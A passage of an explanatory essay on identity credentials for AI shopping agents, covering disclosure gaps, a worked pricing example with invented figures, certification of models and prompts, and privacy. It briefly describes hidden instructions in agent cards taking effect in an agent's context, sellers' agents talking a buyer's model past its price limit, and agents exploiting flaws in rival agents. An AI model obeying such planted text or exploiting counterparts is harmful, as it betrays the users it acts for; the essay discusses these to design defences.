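That doesn't prove that all 21 hide it, because the researchers read documents and didn't test how the agents behaved. The index also predates the EU's disclosure duty of August 2026, so some companies may have changed their practice since. But other findings suggest that websites often can't tell an agent from a person. Only seven agents had published stable technical identifiers that a website could check, and six presented themselves as ordinary Chrome browser traffic. ChatGPT Agent was the only one that signed its requests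 cryptographically.

Published capability test results were available for nine of the 30 agents and covered coding or operating a computer. Developers disclosed no internal safety test results for 25 agents, and there was no information about outside testing for 23. A buyer's agent would need figures for the whole system, but only four of the 30 had a system card for the agent itself rather than the underlying model.

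Only six of the agents supported A2A, and all six were business platforms. A shopper's agent looking for cards in early 2026 would have found few.

### A buyer's agent reads three IDs

Suppose Ines wants a refurbished laptop. One shop sells it at a fixed £420, and other sellers use AI agents that bargain. Each seller's ID includes results from an independent lab, which had two standard buyer's agents bargain for this laptop hundreds of times. One agent ran on a small model and the other on a large one. Ines's subscription covers the small model, and the large one costs £5 per negotiation. All the figures are invented.

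| Seller | Average price with the small model | Average price with the large model, plus £5 | What Ines's agent does if no other seller will bargain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | £410 | £412 | Bargains with the small model |
| B | £430 | £405 | Asks Ines to approve the large model |
| C | £435 | £430 | Walks away and buys at £420 |

If Ines can choose among all three, her best option is Seller B with the large model, although B is much tougher than A on buyers who use the small model. One overall score per seller would hide this. The scores in AgentDID's sample credential wouldn't help, because they don't show what anyone paid.

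Her agent also sets a price limit of £420 in every negotiation, since she can always buy the laptop elsewhere for that price. Ordinary software should enforce the limit, so that the seller can't talk the language model into raising it.

The ID affects the limit more when nobody else sells the item. Suppose Ines's agent estimates that a used guitar is worth between £200 and £300, depending on its condition. If the seller's agent is a poor persuader, a convincing description is fairly good evidence about the guitar, and Ines's agent might go up to £280. If the seller's agent could make almost any guitar sound well kept, a limit of £240 would be safer.

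Whether a stronger model is worth paying for also depends on the size of the purchase. In simulations by Zhu and colleagues, a weaker agent cost the buyer about 2%. At that rate, a stronger model would save £8 on a £400 laptop, enough to cover the £5 fee, but only 20p on a £10 book.

If sellers respond by upgrading too, buyers may gain nothing. When Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a buyer's agent and a seller's agent together, the results favoured the seller, and the two sides gained less in total than before the training.

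### What software does better than a reader

Ines doesn't have to understand or remember the lab's test. Her agent can easily compare six averages before the seller names a price, so an inflated opening offer doesn't influence its plan. The agent also has no reason to read Seller C's high figure as a recommendation, because it treats the figure as a cost. Chan and colleagues compare this with web browsers, which reject sites with invalid security certificates without expecting people to understand the certificates.

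These advantages depend on doing the calculation outside the language model. A model might read a strength figure and then fail to use it, much as the agents that Cosentino and colleagues tested made poor use of the information they had. A few lines of ordinary code could compare the prices and tell the model what to do.

Reading a card is also risky because its free text enters the agent's context, where a hidden instruction could take effect. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues tested whether AI models could screen the 310 cards. GPT-5.5 caught 25 of the 28 untrustworthy ones and wrongly flagged 5% of the harmless ones. A strength field that accepts only numbers would leave far less room for hidden instructions.

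### Who vouches for the figures

A seller who measures its own agent has an incentive to choose a flattering test, and paying someone else to certify the result doesn't always help. Chan and colleagues cite TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. One study found that sites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than sites without it, perhaps because dubious sites had more to gain from being certified. A regulator could instead choose an independent lab, so that sellers couldn't choose a lenient one.

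Even an accurate certificate can go out of date. Chan and colleagues would give a fine-tuned model a new system identifier to show that the old results no longer applied. But a company can also change how its agent bargains by rewriting its instructions, for example by changing the patience number used in Liang and Xu's experiments. The certificate should include a digital fingerprint of both the model and the instructions, which would stop matching if either changed. A trusted execution environment could prove the match to a buyer without revealing the instructions, so the company could keep its trade secrets.

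But many companies adjust prompts often, and retesting after every edit would be expensive. A regulator could accept small changes without a retest for a month or two and have the lab make surprise purchases in the meantime.

### People without agents, and agents with weak points

Ines's neighbour, who shops without an agent, doesn't get this help. He might benefit if Seller C softened its tactics to win back customers like Ines. But a seller that can recognise buyers' agents could treat them well and put more pressure on everyone else. Chan and colleagues worry about a similar divide, where agents with IDs deal mainly with one another, and users without IDs must accept the drawbacks of having them or lose out. So the lab should also send human testers, and the seller should show their results on the screen.

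Agents' IDs can also reveal information about their users. Chan and colleagues warn that companies could use a long-running agent's ID to track it across sites, much as they use cookies to track people. If Ines's agent had to disclose that it runs on the small model, a seller might guess that she has a cheap subscription and not much money.

The seller could use the disclosure against Ines more directly. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes agents that find a flaw in the other side's agent and build a strategy around it, which stronger agents are better placed to do. Seller B would already know from the lab's tests that buyers with the small model pay £430 on average. If an ID confirmed that Ines has the small model, B would know to push her on price.

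This is a good reason not to require the same disclosures from both sides. A law could make businesses publish how capable their sales agents are, while consumers' agents would have to prove only that a real person has authorised them to buy. Sellers may still be able to guess which model a consumer's agent uses from how it writes and bargains. The case for equal disclosure is stronger when the buyer is also a business, because the supplier may be the smaller company with the weaker agent.
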